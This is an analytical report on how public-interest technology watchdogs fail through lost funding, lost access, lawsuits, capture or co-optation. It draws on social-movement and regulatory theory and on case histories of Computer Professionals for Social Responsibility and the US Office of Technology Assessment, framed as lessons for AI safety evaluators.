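# Why public-interest technology watchdogs have stalled or been captured, and what that means for AI safety evaluators

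## What a technology watchdog needs and how it can fail

A technology watchdog is an organisation that examines a technology, or the companies that make it, on the public's behalf and reports what it finds, without owning or selling the technology. Some watchdogs test products in a laboratory. Others read company documents, collect data from websites or advise legislators. Small organisations have tried to do this for computing and the internet since the early 1980s. Many have failed because they ran out of money, lost the data they relied on, grew too close to the firms they examined, or exhausted themselves fighting lawsuits and political attacks.

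AI safety evaluators, the newest kind of technology watchdog, are outside organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or examine a developer's safety practices. They most need to test the models of frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable systems.

A regulator does similar work to a watchdog, but the law lets it demand documents, levy fines and take products off the market, while a watchdog can only look, ask and publish. A company's internal safety team usually sees far more than any outsider, but a manager can reassign its members or shelve their reports. A trade body speaks for the firms that fund it. Andrews and Edwards (2004), reviewing research on advocacy groups, cite the political scientist Jack Walker, who found that 38 percent of the interest groups in Washington came from the for-profit sector,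 where paid professionals argued the case of a particular group of firms.

Some cases are borderline. The US Office of Technology Assessment belonged to Congress, and TRUSTe collected fees from the websites whose privacy practices it certified. Both still fit the definition because they did not make or sell the technology they judged and could not give legal orders.

### The four needs

A watchdog first needs money, because it must pay salaries and rent even when its findings are unpopular. A watchdog that loses its funding stalls, meaning that it closes, shrinks or drops its main work before it has met its purpose. The source of the money also matters. If the company being examined pays the watchdog, both know that the next contract may depend on the last report, and the watchdog can stay open for decades while its judgements drift towards the company's.

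Access means permission, or the technical means, to see the data, systems, documents or people that an examination requires. Someone who tests kettles can buy one in a shop, but someone who studies how a social network ranks posts may need records on the company's own servers, and the company can cut off the connection. Without access, a watchdog may keep publishing, but only about what it can see from outside. A milder failure, which is harder to spot, occurs when the company keeps access open at its own discretion and the watchdog learns to avoid annoying the company for fear of losing access.

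A watchdog also needs legal protection. A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is a suit whose main effect is to burden a critic with legal costs, whether or not the claim has merit. A company can lose such a suit and still benefit, because the critic has spent a year's budget on the defence. Without protection, a watchdog may stop criticizing the company, and other groups that followed the case may decide not to become watchdogs.

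Even a well-funded, well-informed and legally safe watchdog needs an audience able to act on its findings. Shoppers who read that a kettle leaks can buy a different one, but patients who read that their hospital's software is unsafe can do very little, though a health ministry could do a lot. If no legislature, regulator, court or buyer acts on its findings, the watchdog becomes irrelevant, however accurate its work.

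Trouble with one need tends to spread to the others. A lawsuit can strain a watchdog's finances for years after the legal problem is over. An agreement that grants access may include a redaction right, which lets the company remove information from the evaluator's published report. The evaluator then gains access by giving up some control over what its audience can read.

### Capture and co-optation

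A watchdog is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it watches. This can happen through money, staff, access or dependence, without anyone intending it. The idea grew out of the study of regulators. In his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

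Stigler argued that a favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs each member of the public only a little. By his figure, American oil import quotas added $5 billion or more a year to the cost of petroleum products, but no single driver lost enough to make it worth studying the quotas, let alone fighting them. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten efforts to elect someone more obliging, and would have no durable coalition on the other side to offset them.

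Stigler tested the argument on state truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States set looser limits where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so trucks threatened the railways less. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test of the argument, on which occupations won licensing laws and when, gave it much weaker support. Over half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

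Stigler's article is credited with more than it says. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses, starting with overclaiming. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accepts Stigler's insight without the absolutism. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he notes that a rule such as the American requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective may do good on balance and still burden small innovators far more than established firms. An industry's profit from an arrangement is therefore a reason to look for capture, but not proof of it.

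The theory needs some adjustment to fit a watchdog, which cannot fix prices or keep rivals out of a market. A watchdog can instead help a company's reputation with a seal, a clean report, or silence at a useful moment. Stigler's advice needs less adjustment. He thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, and said the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward commissioners on some basis unrelated to what they did for the railways. The equivalent for a watchdog is to ask where the next grant, contract or job will come from.

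In co-optation, by contrast, a critic gets a seat or recognition from those it criticises but wins little of what it asked for. The sociologist Philip Selznick established the term in the study of organisations with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), about the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created this federal corporation in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor river basin. The Authority's leaders promised to work through local institutions, and they handed much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the lobby for better-off farmers. This protected the Authority from a possible enemy but also let that enemy influence its policy, and the Authority ended up siding with those interests against other federal agencies that served poorer farmers.

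Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, which gives outsiders the visible trappings of authority, from informal co-optation, which gives them real power. The Tennessee farm lobby got real power because it could do the Tennessee Valley Authority serious harm in Congress. A small watchdog can seldom do a company comparable harm, so it is more likely to get the trappings. Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* inspired a line of research on organisations as sites of political struggle, as *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) recounts. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis, disputes the book's account of the Authority. It puts more weight on New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and what it calls ruthless domination than on the absorption of a threat.

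### Four ways a challenge can end

The sociologist William Gamson developed a way to sort such endings in *The Strategy of Social Protest*, first published in 1975. He studied 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, calls the study perhaps the most systematic attempt to measure what movements achieve. Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath. The two answers combine into four possible outcomes.

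| | The people it spoke for gained | They did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents did not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

The Camera Audit Project is an invented watchdog with four employees and one foundation grant. It tests the face-recognition cameras that a city's police buy from a single manufacturer, and it speaks for residents whom the cameras mistake for suspects. It wants the manufacturer to publish error rates and the city to retire the worst model.

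In a full response, the city consults the Project before each purchase, the error rates go online, and the worst camera model comes down. In co-optation, the manufacturer invites the Project's director onto an advisory council and prints the Project's logo in its annual report, but the error rates stay secret and the cameras stay up. In preemption, the manufacturer publishes the rates and replaces the model, but credits its own engineers and never answers the Project's letters. In collapse, nobody replies, nothing changes, the grant runs out, and the four employees find other work.

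The middle two cases deserve the most attention because the organisation can do well while the public does not, or the reverse. After preemption the residents are better off, but the Project may look redundant to its funder, and if it loses its funding, nobody tests next year's cameras. After co-optation the Project may be thriving. It has a council seat to describe in its grant applications, and a funder who counts seats and mentions could mistake that for success. Gamson treated acceptance as one of his two measures of success, so co-optation is only a partial success in his scheme.

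The table has no cell for capture. The Project's director could sit on the advisory council for ten years and never soften a finding, which would be co-optation without capture. If the manufacturer became the Project's largest donor and the Project then concluded that its threshold for an unacceptable error rate had been too strict, that would look like capture, regardless of anyone's intentions.

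Later scholars found the scheme too coarse. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, report that researchers have dropped or modified both of Gamson's measures. A group counts as winning new advantages only if it mainly realises its goals, so a very ambitious group can fail by that standard and still win a great deal for its constituents. Constituents may also gain things that the group did nothing to cause. A group can also do worse than collapse if it provokes a backlash. The camera manufacturer, for example, might persuade the state to forbid cities from releasing test results. Giugni cites work by Rochon and Mazmanian, who hold that substantial gains may come more easily once a group has won some acceptance. On that view, a council seat that yields nothing in its first year could be an early stage of a full response, so the scheme works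 best as a description of where a watchdog stood at a given date.

### Money against grievance

McCarthy and Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977) argues that whether a movement succeeds or collapses depends more on money and organisation than on the size of the grievance behind it, a view they call resource mobilisation. They were willing to assume that any society holds enough discontent to supply a movement with followers, provided somebody organises it and puts resources behind it. For instance, older Americans joined lobbying groups for Medicare only after the legislation had reached Congress, and a lobby created by the AFL-CIO union federation organised them. McCarthy and Zald also stressed the role of "conscience constituents", who pay for a cause without benefiting directly from it. And they assumed that an organisation, once formed, behaves as though its own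 survival were its first goal.

The people who benefit from a safer product are numerous and scattered, and most have never heard of the technology watchdog that tested it, so its money has to come from foundations, wealthy donors, governments or the companies themselves. McCarthy and Zald expected this kind of giving to be a low priority that grows when people have satisfied their other wants, and they pointed to the fund-raising troubles of American consumer groups as prosperity waned in the mid-1970s.

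The evidence for the theory is mixed. Gamson found that successful groups tended to be more bureaucratic, more centralised and freer of factions, and several reanalyses of his data at least partly supported him. Jack Goldstone's reanalysis instead found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that broad national crises mattered far more. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that movements do better when they avoid building strong organisations. Thirty years on, Amenta and colleagues take a middle position, in which high mobilisation appears necessary for political influence, but the things that spur it often cause problems once a group has won attention and has to get something done. This suggests that ample funding prevents a watchdog from stalling but gives it much weaker protection against irrelevance.

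### What eight cases can show

This report includes the next seven cases because something went wrong in each. They are Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the Office of Technology Assessment, TRUSTe, the Partnership on AI, the outside researchers who studied Facebook, the Stanford Internet Observatory, and a pair of groups that faced lawsuits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Media Matters. Choosing cases this way has a serious flaw, because a trait that is common among all watchdogs can look like a cause of failure. Suppose that 80 of 100 watchdogs rely on a single funder and 20 have many, and that eight of the first group and two of the second fail. Anyone who studies only the ten failures will see that eight relied on a single funder and may conclude that this caused them to fail. But the failure rate is ten percent in both groups, so the number of funders made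 no difference.

Kolb complains in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars of social movements have the opposite habit, concentrating on strong and successful movements and rarely studying failed ones in depth. Research on the movement against nuclear power focused on France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where mobilisation was strong, and mostly ignored Belgium, Canada and Japan, where it was weak. That made it almost impossible to test whether strength mattered, so Kolb compared eighteen countries. This report has no similarly broad survey of technology watchdogs to draw on, and its eight cases are too few to separate the effects of the four needs, especially when trouble with one so often leads to trouble with another.

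The eighth watchdog, Consumers Union, the product-testing organisation behind *Consumer Reports*, survived. We cannot estimate the missing failure rates from one survivor, but if Consumers Union survived a condition, that condition does not always make a watchdog fail. The failed watchdogs are good evidence about the order of events. If a group lost its main grant in March, laid off its staff in April and had faced no lawsuit or loss of data before then, the case that lack of money ended it is fairly strong, even with nothing to compare it to.

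## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, 1981 to 2013

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American membership organisation of programmers, engineers and researchers. In the 1980s it campaigned mainly against military reliance on computers, and in the 1990s it turned to privacy, workplace technology and public access to networks. Membership peaked at about 3,100, then shrank for two decades until the group dissolved in 2013. Its chief offshoot, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, continued to operate after CPSR closed.

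### A message at Xerox PARC

Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), started the group by sending his colleagues a message saying he was worried about nuclear war and asking what they thought. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2016), he recalled that this took some nerve because people at work never discussed politics. Ornstein had begun his career on military systems and had left his previous employer as its work grew more military.

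By October 1981 the replies had become a regular online discussion. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) reconstruct the group's first decade from archives and interviews. They explain that PARC was known as a place to work on computing without pressure to apply for money from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Xerox's managers did not support the activism, but they did not threaten anyone over it. Researchers from nearby Stanford University joined, and the group chose its name in the summer of 1982. It incorporated in March 1983, according to SNAC's archival record, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*.

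The founders borrowed their model from Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members used their medical knowledge to oppose nuclear war. They also copied its local chapters, each free to pursue its own interests. As a non-profit organisation, CPSR at first only educated the public and did not lobby for particular laws.

The group formed before the two programmes that made it well known. President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against Soviet missiles known as "Star Wars", in March 1983. DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, set out a plan for military artificial intelligence that began with three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots, and a system for managing a carrier battle group. Doug Schuler, a long-standing member, later wrote that the group had begun in order to question the DARPA programme,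 but the group's first messages came two years before that programme.

Members who opposed these programmes were also opposing the main source of research money in their own field. The organisers of a national computer conference refused CPSR a booth in 1983, and some members missed out on research opportunities.

### Arguing from what software cannot do

Early members disagreed about how to object to military computing. Lucy Suchman, a founder, led discussions on whether to call it wrong or to argue only that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical case. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman combined the two arguments in a 1984 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may behave inappropriately in unanticipated situations, and concluded that nobody should use them for decisions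 with potentially devastating consequences.

The most detailed version of this argument came from outside the group. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the missile shield invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, to join an advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, as Parnas (1988) recounts in *SDI*. He resigned within weeks, writing that at the first meetings he could see "the dollar figures dazzling everyone". He then explained why he thought the software would fail, first in short reports and later in the journal article *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985). Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons, but the group sold copies of his reports and sponsored a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn.

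Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, breaks down the case that Parnas made there. The software would have to interpret sensor data, tell warheads from decoys and coordinate weapons over a vast area within minutes. Parnas gave three reasons why nobody could trust it to do this on its first use:

1. Programmers cannot write a reliable specification, because what the software must do depends on how an intelligent enemy chooses to attack. An enemy could, for instance, design a new decoy after the software was finished.
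2. Engineers cannot test the software realistically, because a realistic test needs sensor data from an attack that nobody has seen.
3. Nobody could find and repair a fault during the attack itself. Armies use other complicated weapons many times and fix them after early failures, but this system would get one chance.

Parnas said that his argument did not depend on the size of the program, so better programmers or more of them would not answer it. His standard for trust was the confidence a driver has that the car will start. When an opponent cited the space shuttle as proof that large, complex software could work, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but a president cannot call Moscow to postpone a war.

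Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, argued that the right architecture would solve the problem, because engineers understand hierarchical control well and can build and check each module of a hierarchy separately. Bowyer thinks Parnas won, because Parnas said in effect "We can't test it" and Seitz answered "We can build it". That seems right on the narrow question of testing, since checking each module would catch many faults but would not supply a sample of the real attack to test against. Later evidence came from the much smaller Patriot missile defence system, where software bugs led to two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war, according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*.

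Someone can accept every step of the argument and still want the shield, a limit that also applied to CPSR's method in general. Bowyer cites Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary in 2001, who argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an enemy hesitate to launch. Some of Reagan's supporters hold that the Soviet effort to respond to the programme helped bring down the Soviet Union. Software experts have no special authority on either claim.

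The method took few resources, though. DARPA had approved its plan for public release, so members needed no permission to read it, and a panel member who resigned supplied an insider's view of the missile shield. Jacky writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the debate got national press coverage, including in *The New York Times*. The United States spent $22 billion on the programme over eight years but never built the shield, and nothing in the record ties that outcome to CPSR in particular.

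A smaller case gives better evidence of influence. The FBI wanted to use its national crime database to track people's movements, including those of people who faced no charge. CPSR reported on the system in 1988, and its members argued that the database was unreliable and might produce false matches. The FBI dropped the proposal. Eric Roberts, a later CPSR president, wrote that the report had received public credit for the decision.

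### After the Cold War

In the autumn of 1989 CPSR's president, the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd, asked the annual meeting what the group should do next. The leaders were split among continuing the work on unreliable military systems, taking up several subjects at once, and shutting down. Roberts, then the secretary, described that year as "the most serious fiscal crisis we have had since our founding". Foundation grants had stopped coming in, and the group might not have been able to pay its staff.

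Finn and DuPont give membership figures for only three dates. Other records supply scattered sums of money.

| Year | Members | Money, staff and premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 3,100, in 21 chapters | Fiscal crisis |
| 1990 | No figure | $275,000 over two years from the Electronic Frontier Foundation; no money to replace the departing executive director at once |
| 1991 | 2,100 | $5,000 to organise the first meeting of Privacy International |
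| 1994 | No figure | $20,000 from the MacArthur Foundation for a conference |
| 1995 | 1,800 | No figure |
| 2006 | No figure | Move to a cheaper, shared office |

The departing director, Gary Chapman, was the first person to hold the post. He left to pursue the 21st Century Project, which aimed to turn technology policy towards peaceful ends and received $100,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation in 1990. Finn and DuPont place the vacancy around 1990, but Schuler has Chapman serving from 1985 to 1992.

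The large grant in the table came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, set up the foundation in 1990 with John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow to defend civil liberties online. CPSR (1990) announced the grant that July as support for its Computing and Civil Liberties Project. It was the largest donation CPSR ever received, and Finn and DuPont judge that it probably saved the organisation from collapse.

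The group's output changed quickly. The next issue of the newsletter was almost entirely Barlow's essay about hackers, along with the new foundation's mission statement and legal analysis, and Barlow gave the keynote speech at the annual meeting. In Washington, Marc Rotenberg ran a second office that lobbied officials directly. This annoyed several founders. Before a leadership retreat in February 1991, Winograd complained that lawyers were now doing most of the civil liberties work, using legal and social arguments that computer scientists had no special knowledge of. He suggested splitting the organisation in two. Ornstein agreed that the members' expertise did not qualify them to comment on most of these problems. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on critical systems. He thought it was wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in the subject, particularly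 in military systems.

The evidence suggests that this grant, despite its size, did not lead to capture. The foundation was an advocacy group, not a company that CPSR examined. The newsletter issue that carried the foundation's mission statement also raised privacy concerns about Lotus Marketplace, a database of businesses and households developed by Equifax, the credit bureau, and Lotus, the company Kapor had founded. The money influenced what CPSR worked on much more than what it was willing to criticise.

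Finn and DuPont see a deeper change. In their account, early members held that some uses of computers were too dangerous to pursue, while later members argued that good design could make the technology serve the public. Finn and DuPont think this view left later members poorly placed to resist the computing industry as it grew rich and powerful, but they accept that those members were effective. Later members lobbied the Clinton administration to include community and public-interest aims in its plans for a national computer network, and Rotenberg handed the group's report to Vice President Al Gore.

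### Successors and dissolution

In 1994, CPSR and the Fund for Constitutional Government opened the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, with Rotenberg as its head. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation's money had run out. In 2020, Finn and DuPont described the Center as still a leader in online privacy advocacy. Privacy International, whose first meeting CPSR organised, also became an important campaigner. CPSR launched the Computers, Freedom, and Privacy conference in 1991. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, took over its management in 1999, and the conference ran until 2015. CPSR also hosted the first conference in the United States on participatory design, a Scandinavian labour practice in which workers help to design the systems they will use. The practice later became common in design research.

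CPSR continued for another 19 years after the Center opened. During the 1990s it had a local presence in at least 30 countries, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*, even as its registered membership fell. In 2006 it elected a new board and left its Palo Alto headquarters for a cheaper office in San Francisco, on a floor with other activist groups (Penplusbytes, 2006). CPSR named a winner of its annual award every year from 1987 to 2005, then only in 2008 and 2013, which is another sign of when the group ran down. Stanford holds budgets for some of the last years, according to the Online Archive of California's *Records Accession ARCH-2014-081*, but they are unpublished, so the group's income in its final decade is unknown.

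Schuler (2013) announced CPSR's dissolution on 7 May in *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*. He described CPSR as a "big tent" that had come to cover many subjects, and wrote that hundreds or even thousands of organisations now worked on the misuse of information technology. He added that, apparently, "the age of the participatory membership organizations is over", and that CPSR had noticed the trend in its own numbers. He gave no financial reason. The Canadian law site Slaw, in *CPSR Wraps It Up*, took the announcement to mean that nobody else had CPSR's message in 1981 and many did by 2013. This overstates how alone CPSR was in 1981, since High Technology Professionals for Peace was active in Boston in the early 1980s and Computer People for Peace had organised nationally more than a decade earlier.

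### Money, focus or succession

Money is the easiest explanation to check because the order of events is fairly clear. CPSR's finances failed in 1989, before the Electronic Frontier Foundation's grant and before civil liberties came to dominate the newsletter. Membership was then at its peak, so a lack of members cannot have caused the shortfall. Dues evidently did not cover costs, and the group depended on foundations, which broadly fits resource mobilisation theory. The grants it found afterwards paid for particular projects and did little to cover rent and administration.

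The largest donation in the group's history kept its office open, but it did not bring members back or fix whatever had made them leave. About 1,000 of the 1,300 members the group had lost by 1995 were gone by 1991, while the grant was still running.

Loss of focus fits that better, though breadth alone is a weak explanation. Peter Hubbard, a member in San Jose, complained in 1983 that the group was drifting away from nuclear weapons, but membership grew for another five years. The newsletter had covered civil liberties since the mid-1980s, at first because its editors wanted more variety and good articles on the subject kept arriving. Around 1990, however, the shared danger receded just as the new work stopped drawing on what most members knew. Because both changes happened within about two years and there is no membership count for 1990, the totals cannot show whether people left because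 they felt safer or because they disliked the new programme. Former members' reasons for leaving would settle it. Finn and DuPont interviewed seven leading figures, including Ornstein, Suchman and Winograd, but neither Rotenberg nor ordinary members who quit, which probably gives the founders' complaint extra weight.

Most of CPSR's decline came before the Electronic Privacy Information Center existed, so its success in handing work to specialists cannot have been the cause. The handover better explains why CPSR never recovered. Rotenberg had led its most effective lobbying, and from 1994 anyone who cared mainly about privacy had a dedicated organisation to support.

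Dispersal of this kind is a distinct way for a watchdog to end, and it can leave the public better off than a struggling parent organization would. But nobody decides which subjects get a successor. Privacy had a funder, a capable director and growing public interest. Finn and DuPont trace no comparable spin-off for the reliability of computers in weapons, CPSR's original subject. In 2013, Schuler thought the danger of AI in "battle management" was probably still pertinent and that cheap drones had added to it, even though the subject was no longer prominent on the public agenda.

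## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the US Congress, which created it, approved its subjects and provided all its funding each year. OTA was well regarded and had the largest cash budget in its history when Congress decided to close it in 1995. That one decision was enough because OTA had no other funder, whereas CPSR ran short of money and members over two decades.

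Legislators wanted the office because they relied on the executive branch for technical advice about that branch's own projects. In the 1972 House debate, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act that year, and the office opened in January 1974.

### How a study worked

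In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA whether lie detectors worked. Only a committee chairman, OTA's governing board, or its director in consultation with the board could request a study. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a chairman's request also needed the consent of the committee's senior minority member and then the board's approval. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers.

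A small staff team then reviewed the existing research, since the law barred OTA from running laboratories. For most studies the team also convened a panel of outside experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The panel for a 1993 study of the drug industry included economists, activists and company officials. OTA could not recommend a single policy, so its reports set out several options and the likely consequences of each. In the lie detector study, the analysts found no scientific support for using the test to screen employees. In 1988 Congress passed a law that strictly limited how employers could use the test.

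OTA sent each report to the committee that had asked for it and normally published it as well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists the exceptions as national security secrets and material the board withheld under freedom of information exemptions. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested, so it had far better access than an outside group like CPSR.

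OTA produced nearly 750 publications and in some years consulted as many as 1,500 outside advisers, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Its last full budget was about $22 million. The law capped its staff at 143, but reports from 1995 put the number at 190, which probably includes contractors.

### Earning a reputation for neutrality

OTA lacked a good reputation at first. In its early years, board members placed their own aides on its staff. In 1977 its first director resigned, and a Republican member left the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy, the chairman, had turned it into a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, stopped the board from choosing staff, even though a senator threatened to halve his budget. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, worked to keep the office out of party fights.

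OTA's most damaging dispute concerned the missile shield that Parnas and CPSR also opposed. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist under contract to OTA, wrote that the chance of the shield working as advertised was too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. That year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies, but accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the shield. OTA's 1988 report on the shield was also pessimistic, and it angered Republicans again.

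### The 1995 decision

In 1993 a few conservative members tried to end OTA's funding and failed. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative branch's $2.4 billion budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bulletin *On the Edge* (1995). Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for that budget, said in March that he intended to end OTA's funding. *Congressional Quarterly* had already called the office "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it.

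Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the equivalent House subcommittee, and its bill contained no money for OTA. On 21 June Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving the office into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, a cut of about a third. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House voted 228 to 201 to add Houghton's terms to an amendment by Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, but then rejected the amendment by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democratic members who were trying to vote, and the leaders agreed to cancel the result.

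Before the new vote on 22 June, Packard told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the amendment, and that it would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and prevent a quarter of the cataloguing of new holdings. The House passed it by 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the amendment did not pass, but the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that it did.

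The Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the bill closed the office. On 20 July, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed $15 million to keep OTA's work going. Two Republicans supported him: Orrin Hatch, who sat on OTA's board, and Ted Stevens, who had served on it for nearly twenty years. The Senate voted 54 to 45 against the proposal, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995), so five changed votes would have reversed the result.

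Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single bill. Most came from Packard's and Mack's subcommittees, and on 27 July they agreed to close OTA. After that, members could only accept or reject the budget for the whole legislative branch, and few would reject it over one small office. Congress set aside $3.6 million for the shutdown, and OTA closed on 29 September.

### The case for closing it

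Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Studies normally took 18 months to two years. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted that some lagged behind legislation, but told Leary (1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*) that staff gave interim reports and testimony when asked. Former staff argue that most of their subjects were slow problems that came before Congress repeatedly. OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. This is a good defence of long studies, but it would not have helped a legislator facing a vote the following month.

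Packard's main argument was that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do OTA's work, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job." *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) shows that members had raised the same objection before the office existed. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the auditors were not scientists and the Research Service was busy answering members' requests. The Senate Appropriations Committee unintentionally supported Inouye when it voted to close OTA but refused to move the office's work to the Research Service, on the grounds that the two bodies had quite different purposes and methods.

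Republicans accused OTA of bias mostly in private, though Senator Jesse Helms had said in 1988 that it was "obsessed" with discrediting the missile shield. Critics had a fair complaint that OTA published Carter's 1984 paper without its usual advisory panel. But Republicans who knew the office well defended it. Hatch had quarrelled so bitterly with Peterson over a proposed study of population growth that Peterson resigned in 1979, yet by 1995 Hatch sat on the board and was trying to save OTA.

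The Republican leadership also needed visible cuts. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Center for Study of Responsive Law, reports that former congressman Robert Filner said Gingrich "had to cut something" and that OTA had little political support. Kennedy argued that OTA had saved the government many times its own cost. Its 1994 study of new computers for the Social Security Administration, for example, helped Congress save several hundred million dollars. But OTA used only about one percent of Congress's budget, so closing it was valuable mainly as a gesture, and cutting it by a third, as Houghton proposed, would have been a much weaker one.

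### Why its supporters were not enough

OTA had not lost its access or faced a lawsuit before Congress cut its funding, so the order of events points clearly to money as the cause. Resentment over the missile reports cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress kept raising OTA's budget in real terms until 1992, four years after the last of those reports. Granger Morgan, a former staff member, wrote in 1995 that OTA was small and got lost in the rush to downsize. In CSRL (2026) he also blamed its highly visible work on the missile shield. The two explanations are compatible, since a party looking for cuts would naturally choose an office it already disliked.

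The rules that kept OTA neutral also left it with few supporters in Congress. Because requests came through committee leaders, ordinary members had little contact with the office, and the large group of Republicans first elected in 1994 barely knew it existed. Gibbons said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Erica Goldman similarly argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA had earned both parties' trust but closed because too few members ever used it.

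OTA's balanced board and good reputation won it a majority in the House, where 220 representatives voted to keep it. But they were not willing to defeat Congress's entire budget to save it, and no voters or members were ready to punish party leaders politically for closing it.

A second funder might have kept the office open, but it could also have damaged its independence. Herdman told Sternberg, in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, that advice from the executive branch or private bodies would reflect their own agendas. Relying on Congress alone protected OTA from those agendas but left it with no other source of money when Congress stopped funding it.

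### Attempts at revival

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could restart the office by appointing a board and providing money. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to rebuild some of OTA's capacity, 115 to 252, and in 2018 it rejected one to re-establish the office, 195 to 217. In 2019 the House included $6 million for OTA in its spending bill for the following year, less than a fifth of the office's last budget after inflation, but the final act provided no money for it.

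Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes that defeat largely to a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on government. The reviewers recommended strengthening the Research Service and the auditor, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and adding a congressional science adviser and a coordinating council. They did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002. *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), from Rep. Sean Casten's office, quotes Michael McCord, one of the reviewers, as saying that Congress's repeated failure to agree on reviving OTA was also "part of the equation". This was somewhat circular, because Congress's reluctance helped lead the reviewers to omit the option, and their review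 then gave Congress a reason to reject it.

GAO began doing technology assessments with a $500,000 pilot study of biometric border checks in 2002, and it created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. By March 2025 that team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). In 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. Much of OTA's function therefore survives inside a far larger agency.

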